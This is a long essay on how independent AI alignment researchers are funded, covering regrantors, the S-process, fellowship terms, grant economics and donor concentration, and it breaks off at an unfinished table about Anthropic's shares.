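The donor could avoid these procedures by trusting one person to choose recipients. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund works this way, according to a supporter who replied to the donor. Another donor told JueYan Zhang, a venture capitalist, what kind of recipient to look for, and then mostly did not intervene. Regular reports on the spending help that donor decide how much to add. The supporter considered the fund the best funder in the field.

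A single grantmaker can spend hours with a candidate, call people who have worked with them, and act on a hunch that would be hard to defend to a committee. But if a candidate misleads that grantmaker, no one else at the fund is there to catch the mistake. Longview lists the fund as private, so outsiders can do little to check how well its choices turned out.

Manifund spreads the decisions over 22 regrantors, who have each made an average of about 15 grants worth about $230,000 in total. A candidate rejected by one regrantor can try another, and one regrantor's blind spot affects only part of the money. The grants are public, and some regrantors explain them in detail, as Ryan Kidd did for PIBBSS. This helps donors decide which regrantors to trust with a larger budget, but it probably also discourages regrantors from writing frankly about an individual's weaknesses.

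Having more regrantors also makes it more likely that someone will fund a bad project. If each of 22 regrantors has an independent 2% chance of liking it, the chance that at least one does is 36%. This is a version of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most enthusiastic member of a group can act on a mistake that everyone else would have avoided. The risk hardly matters when a theorist might waste $15,000, but it is a good reason to be more cautious about funding research that could do harm.

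Regrantors don't necessarily widen the search. Asparouhova (2023) points out in *Early stage science funding* that funders tend to choose scouts who already know many people in the field. A researcher who knows none of Manifund's 22 regrantors may be little better off than one who doesn't know JueYan Zhang.

The donor also has to pick the grantmaker. In *A Donor's Biggest Decision*, regrantorfan, an anonymous donor who has given away sums from tiny amounts to millions of dollars, recommends judging pooled funds by their past results, including failures and applications they rejected, rather than by their mission statements. The post also advises caution when a recommendation comes from a friend or from someone who approached the donor. This is sensible, but regrantorfan admits that it is harder to follow in AI safety, where there are fewer funds, they disagree more, and their records are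 harder to assess.

### How the S-process divides the money

In the S-process, evaluators rank projects and donors choose which evaluators to follow. Under the current rules in *Lightcone Commons*, both also list how much they would give each project before moving on to the next, and donors can add projects of their own. When two people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets up to the smaller of the two amounts they listed, and whoever listed the larger amount pays the rest.

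For example, suppose Nina has $300,000 to give and Omar has $100,000. Nina wants one evaluator, Sam, to direct $80,000 and another, Ruth, to direct the rest. Omar wants all his money to go through Sam. Nina and Omar split Sam's first $80,000 three to one, so she pays $60,000 and he pays $20,000. Omar then adds his other $80,000. Sam directs $160,000 in total, and Ruth directs $240,000.

Both evaluators put the same theorist first. Ruth would fund the theorist up to a total of $150,000 and spend the rest on a course, while Sam would stop at a total of $100,000 and spend the rest on a workshop. Ruth and Sam split the first $100,000 three to two, and Ruth pays the last $50,000.

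| Recipient | From Ruth's budget | From Sam's budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | $110,000 | $40,000 | $150,000 |
| Course | $130,000 | $0 | $130,000 |
| Workshop | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

If Ruth and Sam had made their grants separately, the theorist would have received $250,000, which is $100,000 more than even Ruth thought worthwhile. The course would have received $90,000 and the workshop $60,000.

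Sam could get the workshop more money by leaving the theorist off his list. Ruth would then pay the theorist's whole $150,000, and Sam could give the workshop $160,000 instead of $120,000. The extra $40,000 would come from the course. Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) says people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious, which defeats the purpose. Donors can normally see every evaluator's list and can move their money elsewhere. But Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise, so Sam would have a fairly good excuse for leaving the theorist off.

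A few enthusiastic evaluators can outweigh the rest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, although two evaluators publicly disendorsed the grant. In 2025 the fund recommended just over $1m for PIBBSS, of which only $12,000 came from the six evaluators on its main track. The rest came from three evaluators on a track about AI and freedom.

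The fund also runs a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's opinions. It accounted for about 10% of the money in 2025. The averaging gives some help to candidates whom many evaluators like but none strongly favors.

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* argues that evaluators who want money to direct will say what donors want to hear and recommend grants that donors will feel good about. On Lightcone Commons they also have a financial reason to do so, because an evaluator who directs $1m earns $20,000. Habryka replied that evaluators with different worldviews criticise one another's recommendations, whereas a foundation's staff share a reputation and tend to protect it by agreeing in front of the donor. He is probably right if the evaluators disagree, but evaluators with the same views and the same friends would have little to criticise.

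The people choosing also need enough time to learn about the candidates. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, criticizes the fund for saying the job would take 30 hours and then asking for much more. Evaluators had to skim about 200 applications and form opinions on at least 50. If they had spent all 30 hours on those 50, they would have had 36 minutes for each. The writer doesn't think they read a single application in full.

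Some evaluators also misunderstood what their inputs to the software meant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks them for a curve showing how the value of extra money to each applicant falls as the grant grows. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7m, and the evaluator changed some after the writer objected. A commenter who might have been this evaluator said the figure made more sense in context, but endorsed the whole post.

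The organisation that runs the fund replied that evaluators had shared the deeper investigations, and said it would work on the software and the process. Mowshowitz, who took part in the same round, thought the criticisms were valid but was more positive overall. Even the critic guessed that the fund's grants achieved more than half of what a better system could have with the same money.

An evaluator with half an hour for each candidate will rely heavily on what they already know. That favours people with a reputation, even if the process is designed to find people others have missed.

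### Friends and former colleagues

In a small field, the people who know a candidate best have often worked with them, lived with them or taken money from the same donor. When the Long-Term Future Fund decided to distribute much of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, Habryka was one of the fund's managers and also the head of Lightcone, which ran the platform. Lightcone agreed to waive its fees on the fund's contribution, which would have been about $100,000 on $2m.

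A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* approved of this but said personal ties were a bigger problem than fees, since many recipients would surely be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought these ties were inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised them.

Even honest selectors can favor people they know. An evaluator who has shared an office with someone for a year can be confident that the person is good. A stranger with the same ability seems riskier, and backing a stranger who turns out badly is more embarrassing. Donors who want a few great successes should often prefer the stranger, whose work might be much better than anyone expects. But the evaluator bears some of the embarrassment if the stranger does badly and gets only part of the credit if the work succeeds.

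The obvious remedy is for evaluators to declare their relationships and stay out of decisions about people close to them. This works better with several evaluators than with one, because if a sole grantmaker steps aside, nobody is left to decide. In 2025, for example, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were evaluators on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main track. The fund recommended $1.6m for MIRI, and 97% of it came from the freedom track, where neither of them was an evaluator.

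Having an evaluator step aside when a friend is the candidate also removes the person who knows most about that candidate. A donor could let the evaluator answer questions without letting them direct any money to their friend. The other evaluators would have to remember that the answers came from the candidate's friend.

More evaluators won't help much if they all think alike. A commenter under Longview's post claimed that every AI safety grantmaker except the Survival and Flourishing Fund had views closer to Christiano's than to those of the more pessimistic Yudkowsky. This is one person's impression, but if it's right, a researcher who agrees with Yudkowsky could approach several funders and keep hearing the same objection.

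### Reaching strangers

Someone unknown to all the selectors can't win a forum vote or a secret nomination, and won't get an Eigentrust invitation unless somebody already invited thinks of them. Open applications, such as the Transformative AI Fund's, at least let them ask for funding.

Anyone can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had first won a small early grant, called a Speculation Grant. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers picks the people who approve these grants. The fund also requires independent researchers to arrange a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the money on their behalf, before they apply. John Wentworth's $258,000 in 2025, for example, was to go through Lightcone Infrastructure. A researcher who knows nobody at such an organisation may find it harder to arrange a sponsor than to write the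 application.

Lightcone Commons has dropped the requirement for an early grant. According to its application page, it also provides a fiscal sponsor for individuals whose work counts as charitable. This removes two serious obstacles for outsiders, but evaluators still have to notice these applicants among thousands of applications.

Open applications brought Marc-Everin Carauleanu to the Long-Term Future Fund, and very few nominators would have used one of three places on somebody so little known. But they also attract people who are mainly good at asking for money. A donor could let anyone apply for a few thousand dollars by sending a paragraph and a piece of writing, then give the long unconditional grants to some of the people who did something interesting with the money. If there were too many plausible applicants for the small grants, drawing lots would leave less room for favouritism.

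One commenter suggested paying somebody to work full-time finding and interviewing people who want to work on alignment, and applying for other grants on their behalf. If the interviewer spent half of a 1,600-hour working year on one-hour interviews, they could meet 800 people, about as many as applied to the Alignment Project. At a salary of $100,000, that would cost $125 per person. An hour isn't enough to judge whether someone should have two years to work freely, but it is longer than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators could give most applicants, and an interview doesn't require the candidate to know anyone.

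## What researchers gain and lose under each arrangement

An employee of an AI company has good pay and experienced colleagues but rarely chooses what to study. Someone living on grants can study anything, but has to buy their own health insurance, find people to give them feedback and persuade a funder again within a year or so. The other arrangements fall in between.

| | AI company job | Nonprofit job | Mentored fellowship | Stipend fellowship | Self-employment on grants |
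|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Sometimes over $400,000 a year | Lower | About $1,200 to $3,850 a week | $40,000 a year for the Future of Life Institute's PhD students | Whatever the funder agrees to |
| Length | Open-ended | Open-ended while donors pay | Two to five months, sometimes with an extension | Usually one to five years | Often a year or less |
| Topic | Mostly the company's | Often the organisation's | Within the host's or mentor's interests | The researcher's | The researcher's |
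| Feedback | Manager and colleagues | Manager and colleagues | Mentor, usually every week | Varies | Whatever the researcher arranges |
| Models and computing | Internal models, large budget | Mostly public models | Public models, often a large budget | Public models, small budget | Public models, if the grant covers them |
| Publishing | Needs the company's approval | Usually easier | Usually expected | Little required | Free, but affects the next grant |
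| Insurance and visas | Usually both | Usually insurance | Varies widely | Varies | Usually neither |
| Afterwards | Easy to find other work | Contacts in the field | Sometimes a job offer | A degree, for PhD students | A public record, if the work went well |

### Jobs

The Long-Term Future Fund believed that some of its grantees could have earned over $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. They would also have had colleagues, benefits and access to the company's own models.

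In return, they would mostly have worked on the company's agenda. Anthropic says it works "as a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts" and values this over smaller, more specific puzzles. This suits people whose ideas need many engineers and a lot of computing power, but is much less attractive to someone with a theory about what everyone else has missed. Company staff may also have to get their papers past colleagues in policy and communications, as the former OpenAI employee in Transformer's article described.

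Nonprofits pay less than AI companies, but Parikh guessed that many established safety organisations paid more than the fund's grants. A job also provides things that are hard to put in a grant budget. One person who had considered independent research in AI strategy instead took a job running events at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The job's private healthcare helped with the after-effects of a concussion, and a manager helped sort out a project that the employee had been panicking about. Even so, the employee was only about 60% sure that taking the job was the right choice.

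### The terms of mentored fellowships

Pay varies widely between fellowships. At the low end, the *MIRI Technical Governance Research Fellowship* offered $1,200 a week for eight weeks of research on AI governance. The Anthropic terms below are for the cohorts that started in May and July 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. The AI Alignment Foundation runs a smaller programme with AE Studio, which had six places for a September start. MATS has published terms for a cohort starting in January 2027.

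| Programme | Pay | Length | Computing | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | $3,850 a week | Four months | About $15,000 a month | A public output, such as a paper |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | A monthly stipend | Nearly five months | API credits and other support | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar |
| AI Alignment Foundation, with AE Studio | $1,500 a week | Eight weeks | Cloud computing and API credits | A LessWrong post, sometimes a paper |
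| MATS | $1,600 a week, plus housing, travel and weekday meals | Twelve weeks | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work | A research plan and a presentation |

(API credits pay for using a company's models through its public programming interface.)

Anthropic Fellows receive about $67,000 over four months, more than twice the weekly rate at MATS. MATS narrows the difference by providing free housing and food. If these would otherwise cost a fellow $2,500 a month, the MATS package is worth nearly $2,200 a week. These terms change quickly. MATS paid $5,000 a month in its autumn 2026 cohort and will pay $6,400 in the next one.

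Fellows have a limited choice of topic. Anthropic matches its fellows with mentors on projects that fit its research priorities. The AI Alignment Foundation's fellows work on neglected approaches, but AE Studio's alignment team sets the direction and a research manager works with each team every day. A researcher there can spend eight weeks on a very unfamiliar idea without much freedom. MATS fellows apply to work with particular mentors and have an independent project within the mentor's area. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, they can expect at least an hour a week with the mentor, about twice the minimum that Gleave recommends for most people.

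The short terms also limit what fellows can try. Over 80% of past Anthropic Fellows produced papers, which is impressive for four months' work, but it probably means that few spent those months on a question that might have had no answer.

MATS fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply for an extension of 6 or 12 months, and about 80% of applicants get one. The extension pays $7,680 a month and also provides housing and computing. Someone who completed the main programme and a 12-month extension would receive $111,360 over nearly 15 months, without having to look for another funder in between.

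Many foreign researchers will have fewer options. Anthropic sponsors visas for many of its staff but not for its Fellows, who must already have the right to work in America, Britain or Canada. MATS can arrange a J-1 exchange visa for Berkeley, but only for full-time fellows, and it offers no visa support for London. MATS fellows must also work out what tax they owe in their own country, and some will need to set aside part of their stipend to pay it.

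A fellowship can lead to a job. More than 40% of earlier Anthropic Fellows received full-time offers from the company, and MATS says 75% of its alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Many of them might have found such jobs anyway, but an employer who has watched someone work for four months doesn't have to judge them by their blog posts.

Safety fellowships compete with other fellowships for these people. Anthropic is recruiting scientists, philosophers, lawyers and others to spend four months from January 2027 helping its model Claude reason better in their fields. The pay is $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*. That is 1.5 to 2.5 times what a safety Fellow earned in the same time. The science fellowship requires a PhD and professional experience, which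 explains some of the difference. But a philosopher just finishing a PhD could also apply for the reasoning fellowship, and would have a strong financial reason to choose it over a year of unpaid alignment research.

### What a $75,000 grant is worth

The Long-Term Future Fund often offered people about 70% of what it expected them to earn in industry for similar work in the same place, especially if they were new and unproven. A manager compared this figure with the applicant's request. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. Otherwise the manager might adjust that amount, and was more willing to reduce a high request than to increase a low one.

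In setting pay, the fund wanted people to be able to do useful work without a huge sacrifice, but it also wanted to save money and discourage grifters. Some readers asked why it didn't use academic pay as the benchmark. One answer was that professors also receive prestige and tenure, which the fund couldn't provide.

A commenter on *Are funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund willing to give* described how both high and low pay can attract the wrong applicants. A fund that pays only enough to survive on will get more applications from people whom industry wouldn't hire, while one that matches industry pay will attract people who mainly want the money. Paying 30% less than industry is a reasonable compromise, though nobody seems to have tested whether 20% or 40% less would work better.

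The fund's rates varied widely. In early 2023 it approved $6,000 for someone in Buenos Aires to study and do research full-time for six months, and $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's work. Location, experience and how much people were willing to ask for all affected the rate.

By the 70% rule, a $75,000 grant goes to someone who could earn about $107,000 in industry. But the researcher loses more than 30%, because the grant has to cover costs that an employer would otherwise pay. The table compares the two for a single American who pays federal income tax at 2026 rates, takes the standard deduction and lives in a state with no income tax. It assumes that the grant counts as self-employment income, so the researcher pays both the worker's and the employer's share of social security taxes. For illustration, it also assumes that health insurance costs the researcher $600 a month and the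 employee $150, and that the researcher has a three-month gap between grants.

| | $75,000 grant | $107,000 salary |
|---|---|---|
| Federal income tax | $5,300 | $14,300 |
| Social security taxes | $10,600 | $8,000 |
| Health insurance | $7,200 | $1,800 |
| Left after one year | $51,900 | $82,900 |
| Left per month | $4,300 | $6,900 |
| Left per month with a three-month gap after each year | $3,300 | $6,900 |

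The 30% discount becomes 37% after tax and insurance, and more than 50% once the gap is included. The grant would have to be about $122,000 without a gap, or $157,000 with one, to leave the researcher as well off as the employee. The comparison still makes the grant look better than it is, because it leaves out the employer's pension contributions, office and paid holidays. The grant would compare better in a country where health insurance doesn't depend on having an employer.

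The grant may also have to pay for research costs. According to Longterm Wiki, the independent interpretability researcher Yuxiao Li received $45,000 from the fund, of which $35,000 was a stipend and $10,000 was for computing. Applicants who ask for a single round number can easily forget to budget for the two separately, and then have to pay for experiments with money they need for living expenses.

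### John Wentworth's guide, five years later

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth described a very pleasant life as an independent researcher. He was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, set his own agenda and published most of his work on LessWrong. Each grant application took about a day, and he usually heard back within a month. He thought many postgraduates and adjunct professors could earn more as independent researchers than they did at a university.

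Wentworth was clear that "independent" meant self-employed, and that researchers had to decide for themselves what was important and how to tackle it. He thought this suited a pre-paradigmatic field, which needed people who weren't committed to anyone else's approach. He advised newcomers to ask what the most important problems were and how they would solve them, and to use knowledge that other alignment researchers lacked. His own ideas drew on economics and systems biology, among other subjects.

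The application took only a day because Wentworth had already done most of the work. He summarised three ways in which applicants usually won over the Long-Term Future Fund:

- They wrote an application that showed a real understanding of the alignment problem and a sensible strategy, which was rare.
- Someone the fund's managers trusted recommended them.
- They had posts or comments online that showed the same understanding.

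Wentworth expected most newcomers to use the third route. They would have to read other people's work, publish their reasoning with plenty of examples, and respond to criticism before they applied. He left his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant about a year later, though he thought someone who knew from the start what they wanted to do could get one in a few months. Because this preparation was unpaid, the route favoured people with savings or an undemanding job.

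One commenter took longer to get funding. They had blogged in their free time for about a year before applying to the fund, which rejected them with advice on what was missing. They found the advice hard to follow alongside their other commitments. Meanwhile, the rejected application reached another funder, who offered them a grant a few months later.

Much of the advice on writing and strategy still applies, but the funding has changed a lot. In 2021 Wentworth said that the main grantmaker complained of having too few good projects. Two years later the same fund, which has now closed, paused about 40% of the grants it would normally have made because it was unsure of its own income. One applicant wrote to it twice in four months and got no reply.

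Parikh says in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the legal trouble and extra work of making unusual grants, such as those to individuals, had begun to affect what he was willing to consider. EA Funds is trying to make such grants easier. Independent researchers have more places to apply than Wentworth did, but they face more competition and, on Lightcone Commons, a longer wait.

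### When to work alone

Marius Hobbhahn gave more cautious advice before he founded Apollo Research. He had done independent research alongside his PhD for about a year and was about to try it full-time for six months. Independent research seemed paradoxical to him because anyone who can produce a good research agenda will probably find an institution that wants to hire them, while anyone who can't will probably do poor research alone.

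Hobbhahn still thought there were good reasons to do independent research. Students and professionals could test a new field on the side, and some people needed useful work while they waited for a suitable job. Others wanted to work part-time or live far from any office. A few, such as Wentworth, had an agenda that no organisation was pursuing. Hobbhahn thought this last group should eventually mentor others, because an agenda worth funding probably deserved more than one person's time.

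His description of the usual six-month grant is less appealing than Wentworth's account. In it, the researcher makes some progress, runs into unexpected problems and cuts the project down. It is still too ambitious, so they choose one part of it. Then the money runs out, and they publish something unfinished, receive a few kind comments and move on, privately disappointed.

To avoid this, Hobbhahn recommended writing a two- or three-page plan, asking a more senior researcher whether the project was worthwhile, and finding collaborators. He also wanted people to commit at the start to publishing something, even if it only explained what had failed. Researchers who do this trade some freedom for structure without a funder having to impose conditions. A commenter replied that one of the great advantages of independence was being able to drop a project without justifying the decision to anybody.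 The two views are compatible if the researcher can tell a bad project from a week of poor progress.

Hobbhahn also warned that independent researchers get no certificate at the end. A former MATS fellow can put the programme on a CV, and a former employee has a manager who can give a reference. Someone who has worked alone for two years on an idea that failed has to persuade an employer that the work was still worthwhile.

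### When the money runs out

According to *RyanCarey's Shortform*, individuals in effective altruism usually got about 12 months of funding at a time, even if they were highly capable. Carey wanted grants of two to five years. They would save time on applications and let people plan further ahead, but he thought the greatest benefit would be security, which people value more as they get older and especially if they have children.

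The Long-Term Future Fund made repeated grants to Turner and Wentworth, so renewals were possible. But someone in one of the fund's question threads complained of seeing few renewals for independent researchers, and Coefficient Giving's career-transition grants are one-off by default. If a researcher on one-year grants has a 70% chance of renewal each time, the chance of still having funding in the third year is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, which would make most people think hard about leaving a permanent job.

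In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, rmoehn reports having settled on $5,000 a month, which sounds generous to a student but low to a software engineer. This had to cover social insurance, time spent on accounts and taxes, and savings for periods without a grant. Two funds then rejected rmoehn's applications. With no other promising funder and no organisation likely to offer a remote job, rmoehn left the field.

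A person with a stable job should therefore try to secure two or three years' funding before resigning. This is hard because three years at $75,000 a year would cost $225,000, well above the Transformative AI Fund's usual range, according to EA Funds. A researcher might need two funders, or one willing to make an unusually large commitment to an individual.

Researchers usually rely on savings instead. The researcher in the budget would need about $15,000 to keep the same standard of living through a three-month gap, more than a quarter of what the grant leaves after tax and insurance. *Grantees how do you structure your finances and career* asks whether grants are viable at all for someone in mid-career who wants a stable home to raise a family in. One-year grants at 70% of industry pay probably aren't, unless a partner has a steady income.

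Slow decisions also push people towards safer choices. EA Funds notes that applicants who can't get an answer in time may take a secure job or start a PhD instead. Deciding on renewals six months before the money runs out would cost a funder very little, and researchers wouldn't have to spend the second half of every grant looking for the next one.

### A salary for a researcher's own agenda

The MATS Residency removes many of these problems for a small number of experienced people. Residents pursue their own research for 6 to 24 months and earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year. They also get health insurance, a pension plan, paid holidays, visa support and up to $25,000 for moving, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. They have no fixed limit on computing. Even the lowest salary is more than twice the $75,000 grant, before benefits.

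The freedom has limits. Applicants for the track aimed at people moving into AI safety must submit a MATS research plan. Those who want to found a new agenda need a 90-day plan that states when they would stop or change direction, according to MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*. Residents submit evidence of their progress after each block of research, typically every 12 weeks. MATS calls its advisors a resource, not oversight, but according to its *How it works*, they also sit on the panel that reviews the evidence. A researcher who needs a year to find the right question will therefore depend on the panel's patience.

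The Residency will take at most 30 people a year. MATS welcomes applicants without conventional credentials or publications but expects a substantial body of work, so the Residency doesn't replace a first grant. MATS suggests that people whose main problem is money or computing consider a grant instead. It plans to make final offers for the first months of 2027 in late December, and it will be a couple of years before anyone can see what residents do with a full term.

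### Computing and access to models

AI research tools have made it easier to work alone in some ways. A theorist who can't program well can now have an AI agent write and run an experiment, which in 2021 might have required a collaborator or several months of study. This reduces one of the main advantages of an organisation with engineers on staff.

AI tools are less useful for deciding whether an experiment was worth running. Anthropic is paying its new science fellows to find long, open-ended problems on which Claude still falls short, and to test whether Claude can plan experiments and recognise its own blind spots. Its reasoning fellows will work on questions that have no single checkable answer. Gleave wants mentors to teach these same kinds of judgement. An independent researcher who gets both the idea and the criticism from one model may also have no way of noticing a mistake the model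 makes in both. Keeping AI-assisted research checkable is one of the problems MATS wants its residents to work on.

Computing costs can also be a problem. Four months of an Anthropic Fellow's computing budget comes to $60,000, or 80% of the $75,000 grant. Yuxiao Li's entire $10,000 allowance would have covered about three weeks at that rate. Somebody proving theorems may need only a subscription, but an independent researcher who wants to train models or run thousands of tests will have to ask for much more money or choose a different topic.

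More money doesn't necessarily give researchers access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI gives its safety fellows no such access, and Anthropic's Fellows mainly use public interfaces and open-source models. These fellows have much the same access as someone working from home, but they don't have to pay for it themselves. A researcher usually needs a job at the company or a special agreement to study a model before its release, or to study how the company trains and monitors it. This matters little for Wentworth's work on natural latents, but someone who wants to know whether a company's newest model is hiding its goals may have to give up their independence.

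## Who supplies the money and what depends on it

A researcher whose funding has no conditions will still need more money eventually. If only one donor is likely to provide it, the researcher has a good reason to avoid whatever that donor dislikes, even if the donor never asks for anything.

Having several donors helps only if they decide independently. Suppose each donor has a 30% chance of refusing a good project for reasons unrelated to its quality. A project with one possible donor then has a 30% chance of getting nothing. With four donors who decide independently, the chance is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If all four follow the same adviser, it is 30% again.

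### One donor with most of the money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose numbers are often best guesses.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
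|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Manifund | $6m | $6m |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the money will fall from 74% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, although its giving is more than doubling. The three largest funders will supply 90% of the 2026 total. Some funders listed in separate rows share donors. Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both he and Moskovitz are giving through Lightcone Commons, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

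In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving concedes that it and Good Ventures hold "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and asks other donors to correct its blind spots. It gives the example that it was slow to act on its view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of this work in the meantime.

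Coefficient Giving also said it could usually offer outside donors grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. Some were grants that Good Ventures didn't want to make. Others went to organisations that wanted most of their budget to come from other donors, so a dollar from a new donor could allow Good Ventures to give another. Coefficient Giving was looking for new donors when it made this claim, and it didn't show how it arrived at the figure. Allowing Good Ventures to give more also does little for an independent researcher, who usually needs one stipend and doesn't have to balance a budget between donors.

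Theorists have a more direct reason to worry, because the main funder judged most agent foundations research to be below its bar. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours reported this in early 2025 in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, which listed work the funder wasn't supporting. He added that the funder could be wrong. Much independent alignment research is of this kind, so one funder's judgement about quality could affect a large share of independent researchers.

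### Habryka's charge

In June 2024 Good Ventures said it was leaving a few causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. It apologised to the recipients and said the decision didn't reflect the value of their work. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, posted the news on the EA Forum as *An update from Good Ventures*. One commenter replied that Moskovitz gave more to their favourite causes than anyone else did, and would still do so afterwards.

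Oliver Habryka thought the change went much further. In the 2024 LessWrong discussion that began with a plea to let the money flow, he warned people not to leave a job for one year's funding from Open Philanthropy, because the second year might depend on whether they suited its donors' politics and reputation. He called such conditions "unusually hard-to-notice strings", and advised people to negotiate for two or three years upfront or find a second funder as a backup.

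Habryka predicted that Open Philanthropy would avoid nearly anything that might make it or Moskovitz look weird or lose political allies. He expected that nobody would tell applicants this, and that those who didn't work it out and adapt would receive less money. He believed that Open Philanthropy would now turn down most of the people he credited with creating the field, and he doubted that John Wentworth could get its money. He described part of this as speculation about people who had reasons to hide their motives, but he was confident of the broad trend. He also had a stake, since he said his own organisation, Lightcone, could no longer get funding from Open Philanthropy.

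In a later podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he suggested how a few refusals could affect many more grants. Staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be obviously safe for the donors' reputation, not just safe. If Good Ventures would refuse 5 projects in 100, but its advisers know only that these are among a certain 20, cautious advisers will drop all 20. Applicants who have heard about the refusals may decide not to submit a few more. The hosts warned that the episode was pretty one-sided.

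The replies corrected some details. One person asked whether Habryka meant anything beyond conservative projects and the rationality community, the social circle around LessWrong. He answered that Open Philanthropy had also withdrawn from the welfare of AI systems and wild animals, and that he knew of other recipients who didn't fit any announced category. Another person objected that Open Philanthropy had been one of the biggest funders of an Oxford institute on his list. Habryka said he meant what it would fund now. In *Has your organisation lost funding*, a commenter cited a Norwegian think tank to show that Open Philanthropy did fund right-of-centre policy work. Habryka thought the example was irrelevant because he had meant American politics.

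Moskovitz replied in another discussion that he couldn't control which norms the effective altruism community chose, but could control whether he fuelled it. This sounds more like a moral objection than a worry about publicity, though a donor can have both. He also stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff held many different opinions and that many of them disagreed with him. That partly supports Habryka, who thought the staff often wanted to make stranger grants than Good Ventures did.

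Coefficient Giving confirmed in a 2025 statement that its main donor declined to fund some work its advisers considered outstanding, and gave certain conservative groups as an example. Outsiders can't check how often reputation was the reason. Alignment researchers also can't easily tell whether they were refused for that reason or because the funder honestly judged their theory unpromising.

### What has changed since 2024

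In October 2025 Berger said Good Ventures would again consider work in some areas it had left, including digital minds, meaning the possible moral status of AI systems. It would also consider more right-of-centre AI policy and some research on long-run strategy, case by case for the time being.

Habryka guessed, without much confidence, that Redwood Research couldn't get Open Philanthropy money if it applied in 2024. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood disagreed at the time, and he was right. Coefficient Giving says its staff recently recommended more than $70m for Redwood over two years. Moskovitz is now also a donor on the platform Habryka built. Theoretical work has also received $160m for Resolution, though most of that money is for a team with its own leader and agenda.

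None of this tests Habryka's prediction about Wentworth, who received $258,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. The prediction also covered people who say controversial things, and funding for well-regarded laboratories is little evidence about those people.

A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This makes decisions faster and may help unusual projects, since fewer people can object. But strangers now have a harder time reaching those grantmakers. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals so that staff could spend the time on strategy and on recruiting people to fill particular gaps. A researcher whose idea addressed a gap nobody had identified would have been better off with the open call.

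### OpenAI's money for outside research

AI companies could reduce the field's dependence on Good Ventures, but much of the research they would fund concerns their own products. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5m (about £5.6m), around a fifth of the £27m total for 60 projects.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that companies are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theories that don't fit any company's plans. OpenAI thinks this outside work is especially important because today's main methods may stop working as AI improves, and the world would then need research that doesn't rely on them. This is close to the argument for funding projects with different assumptions, though OpenAI has a large stake in the existing ones.

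OpenAI promised that its grant would not influence how the Alignment Project chose winners. The timing makes this promise more credible. The grant was to fund more proposals in the same round, from a large pool that experts had already reviewed, so applicants couldn't have tailored their proposals to a donor they didn't know about. A government body also acted as an intermediary between the applicants and the company.

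That protection would be weaker in a second round, because applicants would know who was paying. With a fifth of the budget at stake, the organisers might also hesitate to fund work that embarrassed OpenAI, though there is no sign of this so far. A researcher who accepts one of OpenAI's own fellowships depends on the company much more directly.

The OpenAI Foundation, a separate nonprofit, is likely to give far more. It held 26% of OpenAI, worth about $130bn, when the company restructured in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI, runs the foundation's work on AI resilience, which includes model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists no way for researchers to apply to the foundation.

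### Waiting for Anthropic's shares

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money, which become available at different times.

| Source | Size | When giving can begin |
|---|---|---|
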